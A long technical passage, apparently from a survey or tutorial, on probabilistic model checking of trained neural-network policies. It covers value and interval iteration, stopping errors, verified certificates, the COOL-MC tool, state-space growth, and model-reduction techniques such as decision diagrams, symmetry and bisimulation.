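Model checkers search the graph before they do any arithmetic. Baier and colleagues describe two searches that find the states where the highest probability of reaching the target, over all policies, is 0 or 1. The first is an ordinary search for states with no path to the target, which get probability 0. The second starts with all states and repeatedly removes every state with no path to the target, then every action that might lead to a removed state. The remaining states have probability 1.

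To find the highest probability of success in the example, the search first removes the failure state, which has no path to success. It then removes *risk*, which might lead to failure. The start and the decision point can still reach success through *safe*, so the search removes nothing else, and both have probability 1.

These results are exact and depend only on which transitions are possible. If *safe* succeeded one time in a thousand instead of three times in ten, the highest probability of success would still be 1, although success would take far longer. Such results hold even if the estimated probabilities are wrong, as long as the model includes exactly the transitions that can happen.

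### Three ways to solve the equations

The remaining states have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. For an induced chain, these probabilities solve a system of linear equations, which can be solved by elimination if the chain is small. For an MDP, the equations also contain a maximum over actions, and the Handbook chapter gives three methods for solving them.

Linear programming turns each action into an inequality and finds the smallest values that satisfy them all. To find the highest probability of failure, it minimises x₀ + x₁ subject to x₀ ≥ x₁, x₁ ≥ 0.7x₀ and x₁ ≥ 0.5, which gives 0.5 for both. Linear programming takes polynomial time, but Baier and colleagues say that it does not scale to large models in practice. Volk and colleagues note that it is popular because users can easily add their own constraints.

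Policy iteration starts with some policy, computes its probabilities from the induced chain, and switches to a better action wherever one exists. Suppose the goal is to maximise the probability of failure and the initial policy is "always *safe*". The value at the decision point is then 0. Taking the risk gives 0.5, so the method switches to it. Under the new policy, *wait* also gives 0.5, which is not an improvement, so the method stops with the right answer.

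Value iteration is usually the fastest method. It starts with 1 in the target states and 0 elsewhere, and repeatedly replaces each value with the right-hand side of its equation. After n rounds, each value is the probability of reaching the target within n steps. Under the even mixture, the value at the decision point rises from 0 to 0.25, 0.3375, 0.368 and 0.379, and approaches 0.385. The probability of failing at the first attempt is 0.25, and the probability of failing within two attempts is 0.3375.

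The step-limited requirement `F<=200 "empty"` needs exactly 200 rounds of value iteration. Without a step limit, value iteration has to stop before it reaches the exact answer. The Handbook chapter's rule is to stop when every value changes by less than a chosen tolerance in one round. Storm's default precision is one in a million. On the orchard game, Volk and colleagues got 0.631357 from value iteration in 0.015 seconds and the same six digits from policy iteration in 0.24 seconds.

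### How value iteration stops too early

The orchard game ends after twenty-odd rounds on average. Value iteration is more likely to stop too early on slower processes. For example, a state might stay put with probability 0.999 and move to the goal or to failure with probability 0.0005 each. By symmetry, the probability of eventually reaching the goal is 0.5. Value iteration starts at 0, and the first iteration gives 0.0005. This change is below a tolerance of 0.001, so the method stops and returns 0.0005.

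| Rule for stopping | Rounds | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Change below 0.001 | 1 | 0.0005 |
| Change below 0.1% of the current value | 694 | 0.250 |
| Change below 0.000001 | 6,213 | 0.499 |
| Upper and lower bounds less than 0.001 apart | 6,905 | between 0.4995 and 0.5005 |

In this chain, the remaining error is always 999 times the last change, and the factor grows as the probability of staying put approaches 1. Even Storm's default precision would be too coarse if that probability were 0.999999, which is realistic for a machine modelled in one-second steps that develops a fault about every twelve days.

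Value iteration also approaches the answer from below, so when it is used to compute the probability of a collision, stopping early makes the policy look safer than it is. A policy with a true collision probability of 0.5 could pass a limit of 0.01.

*Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023) notes that nobody knew a reliable stopping rule until a few years earlier, and that all model checkers relied on best-effort rules without a guarantee. An engineer who gets a probability from an older tool, or from a newer one set to use such a rule, should at least repeat the computation with a much smaller tolerance. If the answer changes, the first one was wrong. If it hardly changes, that is reassuring but doesn't prove the answer is correct.

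### Bounds from both sides

Interval iteration, the method in the last row of the table, runs value iteration twice, with one sequence rising from 0 and the other falling from 1. The true value is always between the two sequences, so the method can stop once the gap is small enough. In the slow example it needs 6,905 rounds instead of 1, but its answer is correct.

For an MDP, the falling sequence of upper bounds can get stuck. In the safe-or-risk example, the upper bound on the probability of failure at the decision point starts at 1. The next value is the maximum over the three actions, and *wait* gives 1 again, so the bound never falls. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (2023) calls this a spurious fixpoint. It arises wherever the agent can cycle among some states forever, because each state's bound then depends on the others'.

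The fix is to find these groups of states first and merge each into a single state that keeps only the actions leading out of the group. Here the group is just the decision point with its *wait* action, so merging just deletes *wait*. The upper bound at the decision point then falls from 1 to 0.7, and next to 0.5. The upper bound at the start follows one round later, and the upper and lower bounds meet at exactly 0.5.

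Interval iteration works directly on the Markov chain induced by one trained network, without merging states. Merging is needed only for bounds over all policies. If a run can circle forever among states of the chain that it cannot leave, the graph search has already assigned those states a probability of 1 if they include a target and 0 if they don't.

### Rounding errors, bugs and certificates

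A correct algorithm can still give wrong answers on a real computer, because processors round numbers to about 16 digits after each operation and programmers make mistakes. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) give two examples in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*. The published pseudocode of one algorithm, meant to be a reliable replacement for value iteration, has an omission that shows up on only 1 of the 78 models in a standard benchmark collection. In mcsta, a model checker in the Modest toolset, the code that applies interval iteration to expected rewards never finishes on some inputs.

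Kohlen and colleagues proved their program correct using Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They first showed that interval iteration converges to the right probabilities, then refined the algorithm step by step into low-level code, proving that each step preserved correctness. Modern processors let a program choose the direction of rounding, so the code rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up to keep the true value between them. The verified code now runs inside mcsta at a speed comparable to other tools. They are replacing mcsta's routines one by one, so an answer still depends on some unverified code.

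*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) reduces the need to trust the model checker by making its answer checkable. The model checker outputs a certificate with its result, which is a set of numbers that a small separate program can verify. A certificate for an upper bound assigns a number to each state. If, for every action in every state, the average of the next states' numbers is at most the state's own number, then every number is a true upper bound.

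The certificate for the claim that no policy in the safe-or-risk example fails with probability above 0.5 assigns 0.5 to the start and the decision point, 0 to success and 1 to failure. At the decision point, *wait* averages 0.5, *safe* 0.35 and *risk* 0.5, none of which exceeds the 0.5 assigned there. At the start, the only action also averages 0.5. These checks prove the claim in one pass over the states, regardless of how the model checker reached it. If 0.4 replaced 0.5, the check would fail at *risk*.

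A certificate for a lower bound needs an extra condition, again because of *wait*. If someone falsely claims that a policy fails with probability 0.9, waiting preserves that probability. The certificate must therefore also give each state a distance to the target, and actions that preserve the claimed probability must reduce that distance. For the true claim of 0.5, the distance is 1 from the decision point, through *risk*, and 2 from the start. For the false claim of 0.9, only *wait* preserves the probability, and it never reduces the distance to failure.

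Chatterjee and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL that their certificates are sound, generated a verified checker from the proof, and extended Storm to produce certificates. They used these tools to certify the reference results of the same benchmark collection. The checker doesn't depend on which algorithm the model checker used, so it catches stopping errors, rounding errors and bugs. For a trained policy, it checks only the probability computed from the chain, not how the chain was built. If the program that builds the chain gives the network its inputs in the wrong order, the certificate can still be valid, but for the wrong chain.

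### COOL-MC and MoGym

COOL-MC connects Storm to OpenAI Gym, a widely used Python interface for training environments. An engineer supplies an MDP in the PRISM language and, optionally, a separate Gym environment for training. Without a separate environment, COOL-MC turns the PRISM model into a simulator and trains the agent there, so training and checking use the same rules. If the engineer supplies both, COOL-MC assumes no formal relation between them, and the engineer is responsible for making them agree. COOL-MC can check a policy at any point during training. Building the chain usually takes longer than solving it.

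MoGym, which Gros and colleagues published in 2022, is a similar tool built on the Modest toolset. It also trains agents on a formal model, but it assesses them by statistical model checking, which estimates the probability from sampled runs. Gross and colleagues say that COOL-MC, unlike MoGym, can analyse policies that allow several actions in a state and can change a network's input values before the check. Changing the inputs has proved useful for finding out why a policy behaves as it does.

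### Finding the dangerous step

For Frozen Lake, the model checker computed a 0.18 probability that the trained agent falls into the water. The equations give a value for every state, so the model checker can also show where the risk comes from. The agent always reaches tile 9, about halfway across, without falling in. From there it tries to move down. If it slips sideways to tile 10, its probability of reaching the goal drops to 0.76, and it can slip from there to tile 6, the only tile from which it ever falls in.

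On tile 6 the network correctly chooses "left", straight towards a hole. The standard map has holes to the left and right of this tile, and an agent that slips moves at right angles to its chosen direction. Choosing "left" therefore risks one hole, while "up" or "down" would risk both.

A small change to a model can affect the result more than numerical error does. In the same lake, with probabilities of exactly one third, the highest probability of reaching the goal is 14/17, or about 0.8235. Gross's later version rounds the probability of the intended move to 0.33, which lowers the maximum to 0.822. The difference is more than a thousand times Storm's default precision.

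### Trained policies that fall short of the optimum

Larger case studies have found policies that perform much worse than they could. In 2026, Gross trained a network to order platelets in a model of a Dutch regional blood bank. Platelets keep for about five days. Each day the network receives the stock by age and outputs an order, and then random demand arrives. The penalty for a shortage is five times the penalty for an expired unit. After 25,000 training episodes, the stock ran out within 200 steps (100 days) with probability 0.029, and the store filled up completely with probability 0.011.

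The lowest possible risk is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for running out and 0 for filling up. The network's risk of running out is roughly a hundred million times the minimum. This comparison is somewhat unfair because each minimum is for one requirement alone. A policy that orders as much as possible hardly ever runs out, and one that orders little never fills the store, but neither would be very useful to a blood bank. A multi-objective query could show how low both risks can go under a single policy.

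The label "empty" holds when the total stock is zero. In the model, the day's order arrives in the same step in which patients use up the old stock. If demand exceeds the old stock while an order is on its way, some patients go without, but the arriving order keeps the new stock above zero, so the label does not hold. The probability of unmet demand may well be higher than 0.029, which is the probability of an empty store.

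Even so, the chain makes it possible to compute quantities that would be hard to estimate by simulation. Gross computed a probability of 0.015 that stock falls from at least five units straight to zero, with no low-stock warning. These sudden drops account for about half of all stockouts. The network also orders 19 units at a time so rarely that the expected wait for such an order is about 400 million steps, or more than 500,000 years. Ordinary value iteration can stop too early when an event takes this long to occur, so this figure is worth confirming with interval iteration.

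In another 2026 study, Gross trained a network to maintain three bridges for 20 years. Each bridge has a condition from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent). Every year the network chooses no action, minor repairs, major repairs or replacement for each bridge, within a budget renewed every four years. Under the trained network, the probability that at least one bridge fails is 0.0355, and the probability that at least one falls into poor condition is 0.36. The lowest achievable value for both is 0.

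Gross made up most of the transition probabilities, so 0.0355 doesn't describe real bridges. The zero is more robust because it depends on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. In the model, a neglected bridge starts at level 7 or better and loses at most one level a year, so a good policy always has time to repair it. We can be fairly confident that the network allows avoidable failures, but we don't know how many there would be in practice.

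Gross then altered the network's input so that the plan always appeared to be in its last four years. The probability of failure rose to 0.075. The network had apparently learned to save on maintenance towards the end of the plan, because bridge failures after year 20 carry no penalty. A requirement that covers only those 20 years has the same gap, because it sets no condition on the state of the bridges at the end.

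The network almost never spent its whole budget, which Gross reads as a sign of caution. Another possible explanation is that COOL-MC replaces an unavailable action with the first action in alphabetical order, which here is to do nothing to any bridge. When the network chooses repairs that exceed its remaining budget, no bridge is repaired and the money stays unspent. Counting how often COOL-MC replaced an action would show which explanation is right.

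### States outside the check

All six taxi networks with weights written by language models completed two jobs with probability 1. Gross then checked the same networks, unchanged, on a model with three jobs. Four completed the third job with probability 1, and the other two with probability 0.

The two models behave identically until the second job is done, so the failing networks must go wrong after that. The first check could not detect this because the two-job requirement, like the delivery robot's until formula, places no condition on what happens after the goal is reached.

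Counting optimal decisions can also make a good policy look bad. Two of the networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of states and still completed both jobs with probability 1. The network that scored 98.4% but broke the fuel requirement was easy to repair. Gross's program gave the language model Storm's result, a sample of the network's decisions, and one simulated run, but didn't mark the faulty decisions. One further edit to the weights brought the probability back to 1.

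## How the number of states grows and where the check stops

An engineer can estimate whether a model will fit in memory before running anything. The estimate uses the range of each variable, the number of possible results of each action, and the memory and time each state took on similar models. It will be rough, but an error of a factor of two rarely changes the conclusion, because adding one moving object can multiply the number of states by a hundred.

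### Polynomial time and exponential size

The algorithms that Baier and colleagues give for PCTL run in time polynomial in the size of the MDP, meaning its number of states and transitions. Model checking is still notorious for running out of memory, because the engineer writes a short program that generates the MDP, and the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of variables in that program. In the PRISM language, forty yes-or-no variables take forty lines and can produce about a trillion states. Visiting each state once, at a million per second, would take almost 13 days.

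Large numbers also let a short description produce many states. The declaration `x : [0..999999]` is hardly longer than `x : [0..9]`, but it allows 100,000 times as many values. For this reason, Baier and colleagues assume for the polynomial bound that costs and cost limits are written in unary, so that a limit of 1,000 counts as a thousand symbols instead of four digits.

### Estimating the size from the variables

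In Gross's three-bridge maintenance model, a state contains the condition of each bridge (0 to 9), the remaining budget (0 to 10), the year of the budget cycle (four values), the year of the plan (0 to 20), and a flag for whether the first step has drawn the starting conditions. Multiplying the number of values each variable can take gives an estimate of 10³ × 11 × 4 × 21 × 2, or 1,848,000 states.

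The MDP actually has 156,579 states, less than a tenth of that. The year of the budget cycle follows from the year of the plan, and the flag changes only once, so these two variables add almost no states. Without them the product is 231,000. Other combinations never occur because, for example, the bridges start in good condition and wear slowly, so none can be close to failure in year 2. The product of the ranges is therefore an upper bound, and it is worth looking for variables that depend on each other before giving up on a model.

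Transitions usually take more memory than states. Each of the three bridges has four possible treatments, which makes 4³ = 64 joint actions, and a full budget covers 63 of them. If each bridge either keeps its condition or drops a level, a joint action has eight possible results, so a state could have up to 504 transitions. The MDP has 50.9 million transitions, or about 325 per state.

For each transition, a tool must store at least its probability and the number of the state it leads to. *UMB* (Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026) presents a common file format for probabilistic models, and its example uses 8 bytes for each probability. With another 4 to 8 bytes for the next state, the bridge MDP takes 0.6 to 0.8 gigabytes. Gross could check it on a machine with 16 gigabytes.

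A fourth bridge would multiply the number of states by about ten, raise the number of affordable joint actions from 63 to 225, and nearly double the number of possible outcomes of each action. The model would then have roughly 3 billion transitions, which would take at least 37 gigabytes to store. The chain induced by the trained network would probably still fit easily in memory. For three bridges, it has 27,856 states and only 227,468 transitions, because the network selects a single action in each state.

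### Why probabilities add to the cost

Baier and colleagues attribute the added difficulty of handling probabilities to linear programs and harder graph algorithms, but probabilities also take more memory. To check whether a bad state is reachable in a model without probabilities, the checker only has to remember which states it has visited. It can regenerate their transitions from the program when needed and stop at the first bad state. A probability, however, depends on all the runs that lead to a bad state. The solver goes through every transition in each round, so tools normally keep the transitions in memory, together with at least one 8-byte value per state. Lecture slides on PRISM describe multiplying a matrix by a vector of real numbers as the characteristic operation. Some tools compress the matrix, but Andriushchenko and colleagues note that probabilistic model checkers now very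 often list every state and transition explicitly.

The solving time is roughly proportional to the number of transitions times the number of rounds. With 30 million transitions and the 6,905 rounds that interval iteration needed on the slow example, the solver performs about 200 billion multiplications. This takes minutes on an ordinary processor, so memory tends to run out before solving time becomes a problem.

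The number of states can still be a poor guide to how long a check takes. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe a continuous-time model of an attack on Bitcoin. It has only 11,475 states, and the question is whether an event happens before a deadline. They stopped one of Storm's algorithms after two minutes because it had not found an answer. After Storm reduced the model to 7,551 states, a different algorithm in mcsta took 13 seconds.

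### Three movers on a grid

In 2022 Gross and colleagues measured how large a model COOL-MC could check on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory. In their collision-avoidance model, an agent must avoid two moving obstacles on a square grid. The agent and the two obstacles each have a row and a column, so an n by n grid has n⁶ possible arrangements.

| Model | MDP states | MDP transitions | Chain states | Chain transitions | Building (s) | Checking (s) |
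|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 17 | 152 | 14 | 34 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Smart Grid | 271 | 10,144 | 40 | 176 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 39,608 | 252 | 507 | 4.78 | 0 |
| Stock Market | 14,760 | 89,506 | 130 | 377 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Crazy Climber | 57,344 | 499,712 | 8,193 | 32,772 | 175 | 0 |
| James Bond | 172,032 | 3,182,592 | 159,744 | 1,105,920 | 1,997 | 0.28 |
| Collision 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 118,595,768 | 1,000,000 | 29,256,683 | 3,106 | 226 |
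| Collision 11 × 11 | 1,885,813 | 211,956,692 | 1,771,561 | 52,433,826 | 3,909 | 314 |
| Collision 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 359,797,152 | 2,985,984 | 89,198,366 | 6,619 | failed |

Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP for the 10 by 10 grid. The chain induced by the trained policy did fit in memory, and Storm computed that the agent takes about 471 steps on average before it collides. On the 12 by 12 grid, COOL-MC spent almost two hours building the chain, and then the check failed.

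At 16 bytes per transition, the chain on which the check failed takes only 1.4 gigabytes. The laptop also had to hold a table of the states already visited, working copies of the matrix, the training software and the operating system. The check succeeded with 52 million transitions and failed with 89 million, so this set-up needed between 90 and 150 bytes of total memory per transition. That range is safer for planning than 16 bytes, although a more memory-efficient tool could need less.

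Building the million-state chain took 3.1 milliseconds per state and accounted for 93% of the total time. Building took 2.2 milliseconds per state on the two larger grids, 12.5 for James Bond, and about 1.8 in Gross's bridge study. The bridge study's time rose to between 88 and 98 milliseconds per state when Gross had COOL-MC alter one of the network's inputs before each query. The best way to estimate build time is therefore to time the first few thousand states of the actual model and extrapolate.

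A third obstacle would add two coordinates and multiply the number of states by n², which is 100 on the smallest of these grids. Building 100 million states at 3.1 milliseconds each takes three and a half days. The chain would have at least 2.9 billion transitions, and more if the new obstacle moves at random, because each existing transition splits into several. Based on the laptop's figures, this would require at least 260 gigabytes. A large server has that much, but a fourth obstacle would multiply all these figures by 100 again.

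### When fixing the policy helps

Fixing the policy reduced the taxi model from 8,576 states to 252, or 3% of the original number. It reduced the James Bond model, based on an Atari game, only from 172,032 to 159,744, or 93%. In the collision model the policy still reaches all n⁶ arrangements, but the number of transitions fell to a quarter, as one would expect if the agent has four moves to choose from.

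Fixing the agent's policy sharply reduces the number of reachable states when the agent's choices determine where the system goes. For example, a taxi that follows one route never visits most of the grid. But obstacles that move at random eventually reach every position whatever the agent does. A policy that gives every available action a nonzero probability, as many do during training, can reach every state that any policy can reach, so its chain has as many states as the MDP.

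The number of states also depends on the requirement, because COOL-MC does not explore past the point where the answer is settled. Gross's chain has 27,856 states and took 51 seconds for the probability that a bridge fails. It has 5,174 states and took 6.5 seconds for the probability that a bridge falls into poor condition, which happens earlier.

There is no formula for the size of the chain, but simulation gives a rough indication. If the number of distinct states stops rising after a few thousand simulated runs, the chain may be small, though the runs can miss states that the policy rarely visits. If almost every run still adds new states, the chain is far larger than the sample.

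### Several agents

Each added agent multiplies the number of states, as an added obstacle does, and also the number of actions. Five delivery robots on a 10 by 10 grid have 100⁵, or 10 billion, joint positions, and with four moves each they have 1,024 joint actions in every position. Fixing all five policies leaves one joint action per position, but most of the positions may still be reachable. If one robot's policy is unknown, the model is still an MDP because that robot's choices remain open.

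Counting interchangeable agents instead of tracking each one reduces the number of states, but often not enough. *Inform* (2024) translates epidemic models, which divide a population into groups such as susceptible, infected and recovered, into PRISM programs with a counter for each group. A population of 100 can be divided among three groups in 5,151 ways, and among ten groups in about 4 trillion. Even on the simple three-group model, the model checker Storm began to run out of memory at small populations, though the requirement being checked and the translation also add to the memory needed.

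### Formulas and counters

Adding operators to a PCTL formula requires little extra computation. The checker works through the formula from the inside out and computes the states that satisfy each part, so the total computation is the sum of the computation for each part.

Checking an LTL formula can multiply the number of states, because the checker pairs states of the model with states of the formula's automaton. In the safe-or-risk example, four model states and three automaton states give at most 12 pairs, of which 7 are reachable. But the size of the automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For example, 2 to the power 2ⁿ is 16 for n = 2, 256 for n = 3, 65,536 for n = 4 and about 4.3 billion for n = 5. No algorithm avoids doubly exponential growth in the worst case. Baier and colleagues report that the problem is complete for 2EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable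 in doubly exponential time, even if the question is only whether a probability is 1.

They add that this is often not serious in practice, since useful formulas tend to be short. But some short formulas still need large automata. Suppose a robot must visit ten rooms in any order. The formula is `F "room1" & F "room2"` and so on, but the automaton has to track which rooms the robot has visited, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. Pairing these states with those of the million-state collision chain gives up to about a billion pairs.

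A time limit in the requirement adds rounds of computation but no states. But if the network takes the current time as an input, time becomes part of the state. The bridge network takes the year as an input, so the model needs a separate copy of the bridge conditions for each year of the plan.

Checking a limit on energy or cost takes more computation. The algorithm in the Handbook computes a probability for every state and every remaining amount of energy, so a million states and a limit of 1,000 units require about a billion values. If every action uses at least one unit, the solver can start with the smallest amounts and discard values it no longer needs. If also no action uses more than five units, it only has to keep the values for the last five amounts. Discarding values saves memory but hardly any time.

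Counters without an upper limit can make the number of states infinite. Volk and colleagues mention this danger for Stormvogel, a Python library that stops building a model at a configurable number of states. A counter of deliveries usually needs only the values up to the number in the requirement, plus one value for anything higher.

### Policies with memory

A policy with memory may act differently in the same state, so the chain must record the memory as well. If the memory has m possible values, the chain has up to m times as many states. If the policy is a network that reads the last four observations, each state of the chain must include all four. A model with 10,000 states and five possible next states for each can have 10,000 × 5³ = 1.25 million sequences of four states.

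Recurrent networks carry a list of real numbers from one step to the next. Two different histories will rarely produce exactly the same numbers, so the chain may never return to an earlier state. Its states then form a tree. With four possible results per step, there are about a million histories after ten steps and a trillion after twenty. Exact checking works only for short runs, or after someone has replaced the network's memory with a finite one.

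### Partial observation

Agents often need memory because they cannot see the whole state. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot on a four-by-three grid. The robot sees only the colour of its cell, and several cells share a colour. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. The robot is safe if it makes three moves to the right and then goes up and down between two cells of different colours, but it cannot tell whether all three moves succeeded. A controller that counts the moves using four memory values keeps the robot safe with probability at least 0.9³ = 0.729.

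This controller is easy to check because its chain has at most 12 × 4 = 48 pairs of cell and memory value, plus any states for leaving the grid. In general, checking takes time polynomial in the size of the model and of the controller.

No algorithm can decide, for every partially observable model, whether there is a policy that stays safe with probability above a given threshold. The best action may depend on everything the agent has observed. The agent can summarize those observations as a probability for each state it might be in, but there are infinitely many such combinations of probabilities.

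Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if any policy exceeds the threshold, then one with finite memory does too. A program could therefore check all controllers with one memory value, then all with two, and so on. It would eventually find a good controller if one exists, but otherwise it would run forever, and no general rule can determine when to stop it. Their own method builds a small controller from the actions chosen by a sampling-based planner, then checks it with Storm. If the planner has no good policy, the method can fail or never finish.

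The undecidability result rules out an algorithm that works for every model, but particular models can be easy. Volk and colleagues changed the orchard game so that someone steals fruit before the start and the players cannot see how much is left on each tree. Storm's lower and upper bounds on the best probability of winning agreed to five digits, at 0.65986. If the players could see the trees, their best probability would be 0.66574. Storm took significantly longer on this version than on the fully visible game.

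An engineer who has a trained network with finite memory can still compute its probability of failure. But the engineer may have no benchmark for it, because nobody can be sure of computing how well the best policy would do with the same observations.

### Continuous quantities and images

Dividing continuous quantities into intervals makes the number of states grow exponentially with the number of quantities. A robot arm with six joints has six angles and six speeds. Ten intervals for each give 10¹² states, and a hundred give 10²⁴. Ten intervals would be very coarse for an angle, so an exact check of a discretised arm is infeasible.

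Image inputs have far more possible values. Networks that play Atari games often receive pictures of 84 by 84 pixels with 256 shades of grey, and the number of possible pictures has about 17,000 digits. Nearly all of them are noise that the game never displays. If a program generates the picture from a small number of variables, the model can contain just those variables, and the tool can draw the picture for each state before querying the network. The number of states then depends on the game's variables rather than the size of the picture.

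This does not work for a camera on a real road. Light, weather and the appearance of other cars affect the picture, and nobody has a complete list of the variables or their probabilities. An engineer can instead model the positions of the cars and treat the camera's mistakes as random, with estimated error rates. The check then covers the part of the policy that acts on the positions, and its result depends on those error rates being right.

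### The largest models so far

In 2015 Hartmanns and Hermanns, who develop the Modest toolset, used explicit model checking on MDPs with up to 3.5 billion states by storing the states on disk. Symbolic tools can go further on very regular models, because decision diagrams store repeated structure only once.

It is hard to give one current record for the number of states a tool can check. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) describes the 2023 competition for probabilistic model checkers, which compared tools in separate categories. The report measures running times in some categories but only lists the tools in others, such as models with unknown parameters. A state count alone would also mean little, since a billion states with two transitions each are easier to store than 100 million states with 300 each.

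The limit for trained networks is lower because the tool has to query the network in every state. At 2.2 milliseconds per state, COOL-MC's procedure can add about 39 million states a day, and a billion would take 25 days. Querying the network for thousands of states at once on a graphics processor should be much faster, but memory would then be the limit again. At 30 transitions per state and 100 bytes per transition, a server with a terabyte of memory can hold about 330 million states.

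Published checks of neural policies with COOL-MC are far below that. The 11 by 11 collision grid from 2022, with 1.8 million states, is larger than the newer case studies on bridges and sepsis. Those were chosen for their subject, not to test the limit. For a new project, a chain of up to a few million states is a reasonable target on an ordinary computer, and tens of millions are plausible on a large server.

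Building the chain takes the most computation, so it helps to save the chain for reuse. Storm, PRISM and mcsta can all now read and write the format of Andriushchenko and colleagues, so an engineer can use any of the three to check further requirements on a saved chain, provided that it includes the states those requirements refer to.

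## Standard ways to shrink the model, and which survive a neural network policy

The Handbook describes several ways to get the exact answer without visiting every state one by one. Each relies on some regularity, such as identical components or actions whose order makes no difference. Environments tend to be regular because engineers build them from repeated parts, but training doesn't ensure that a network preserves those regularities. An irregular network makes decision diagrams use more memory, and it can make symmetry reduction give a wrong probability.

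### Decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram stores a set of states as a graph of yes-or-no questions about the variables, asked in a fixed order. To find out whether a state belongs to the set, a program starts at the top and follows the answers down to "in" or "out". Where two parts of the graph are identical, the diagram keeps only one copy. For example, the set of all states of 40 switches in which an even number are on has 2³⁹ members, about 550 billion. Its diagram has only 79 nodes, one for the first switch and two for each of the others, because all that matters at each switch is whether the count so far is even or odd.

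A model checker that works on binary decision diagrams can compute the successors of a whole set of states in one operation. In 1990 Burch, Clarke, McMillan, Dill and Hwang used this technique to check a hardware pipeline with more than 10²⁰ states, too many to list individually.

The saving depends on the order in which the diagram tests the switches. For the set of states in which 20 switches match 20 others, a diagram that tests each switch just before its partner has 60 nodes. If it tests the first 20 switches before any of their partners, it needs a separate path for every combination of their values and grows to about 3 million nodes.

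For probabilistic models, the diagrams end in numbers instead of "in" and "out". This works well for the transitions of a regular model, where the same few probabilities recur, but less well for the results, because nearly every state may have its own probability of failure, and then few parts of the diagram can be shared. Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *1–2–3–Go!*, say that symbolic techniques, abstraction and symmetry reduction are harder to apply efficiently to models with probabilities.

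A trained network can make the diagram for the induced chain larger, because the diagram must also encode which action the network takes in each state. A handwritten rule such as "brake if the distance is below 5" has a small diagram, but a network compares weighted sums of its inputs. A diagram that tests 40 yes-or-no inputs one at a time needs separate nodes for partial sums that could still lead to different actions, and after 20 inputs there can be a million such sums. The model checking result is still correct, but the diagram may be no smaller than a plain list of the states. If the tool gets the actions by querying the network in every state, it has to visit all the states even if the final diagram is small.

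### Partial-order reduction

If two robots in separate rooms each take ten steps, and either may move next, the model has 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of positions. The order of the moves doesn't affect where the robots end up, so partial-order reduction explores only one order, such as all of one robot's moves and then all of the other's, and visits 21 combinations. With ten robots, it visits 101 combinations instead of about 26 billion.

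The method requires independent actions, meaning that neither action enables or disables the other and that both orders lead to the same states with the same probabilities. The requirement being checked must also not depend on the intermediate states that the reduction skips. The conditions are stricter in an MDP, because a policy may wait for the result of one robot's random move before choosing a move for the other. A reduction that always moves the second robot first would exclude that policy.

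A single network that reads both positions and steers both robots might send the second robot left if the first has already moved, and right otherwise. The robots' moves then depend on each other even though a wall separates them. Giving each robot its own network, with only its own room as input, makes their moves independent again.

Partial-order reduction removes alternative orders of actions. It has little to remove when a single deterministic network chooses every action, because those choices already fix the order in the induced Markov chain. The method remains useful where something else determines which component acts next, such as message delays between machines.

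### Symmetry

In a system with identical components, swapping two of them gives a state that behaves the same way. Symmetry reduction keeps one state from each group of states related by such swaps. *Efficient Symmetry Reduction and the Use of State Symmetries* (2010) notes that n components can have up to n! symmetries. On the 10 by 10 grid of the collision model, five obstacles have 10 billion arrangements. If all five move by the same rule and it doesn't matter which is which, about 92 million remain.

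The requirement has to be symmetric too. *Model Repair via Symmetry* (2022) uses only symmetries that the model and the formula share, so the requirement can be "never hit an obstacle" but not "never hit obstacle 3". According to *Chiefly Symmetric* (2012), a study of operating-system processes that compete for a lock, PRISM's built-in symmetry reduction requires completely indistinguishable components. The study singled out one process and treated the rest as interchangeable. Because all the processes behave identically, the results for that one hold for the others.

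A network usually has separate inputs, with separate weights, for each obstacle's coordinates. Ordinary training doesn't force it to react the same way when two obstacles swap places. It may avoid obstacle 1 approaching from the left but hit obstacle 2 in the same position. If the representative state has obstacle 1 on the left, the reduced model leaves out the crash and the computed risk is too low.

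An engineer can enforce the symmetry by sorting the obstacles by position before passing them to the network. Two arrangements that differ only by a swap then produce the same input, and so the same action. The sorting step must also run on the real machine, because otherwise the machine would follow a different policy from the one in the model. Some network designs apply the same function to every obstacle and add up the results, which makes them symmetric without sorting.

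### Merging equivalent states

Bisimulation merges states that behave identically, even if swapping components doesn't turn one into the other. Two states of a Markov chain are bisimilar if they have the same labels and the same probability of moving into each group of bisimilar states. In an MDP, every action in one state must have a counterpart in the other with the same probabilities. The algorithm starts with one group for each combination of labels, then splits any group whose members differ in their probabilities of moving into each group, until no group needs splitting. Azeem and colleagues describe the result as the smallest model that satisfies the same set of temporal-logic formulas.

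For example, a robot might be able to leave either room A or room B by the lift, which fails with probability 0.01, or by the stairs, where it falls with probability 0.1. The two rooms are equivalent in the MDP. But a network that takes the room as an input may choose the lift from A and the stairs from B, so its probability of failure is 0.01 from A and 0.1 from B. A tool that merged the rooms and then queried the network only in A would report 0.01 for both.

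Building the induced chain first and merging its states afterwards is safer. The chain already contains the network's choices, so the merging is correct for any network, and it can combine states that are not equivalent in the MDP. For example, if the lift in B is less reliable, the rooms differ in the MDP, but they are equivalent under a network that always takes the stairs. However, merging afterwards does not reduce the time spent building the chain, which was 93% of the total for the million-state collision chain.

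### Contracts for the network

Compositional reasoning checks components separately, which avoids building the combined model and multiplying the components' states. Each component gets a contract with an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. In the simplest rule, if a component M₁ satisfies requirement P whenever its surroundings satisfy A, and the rest of the system, M₂, satisfies A, then the whole system satisfies P.

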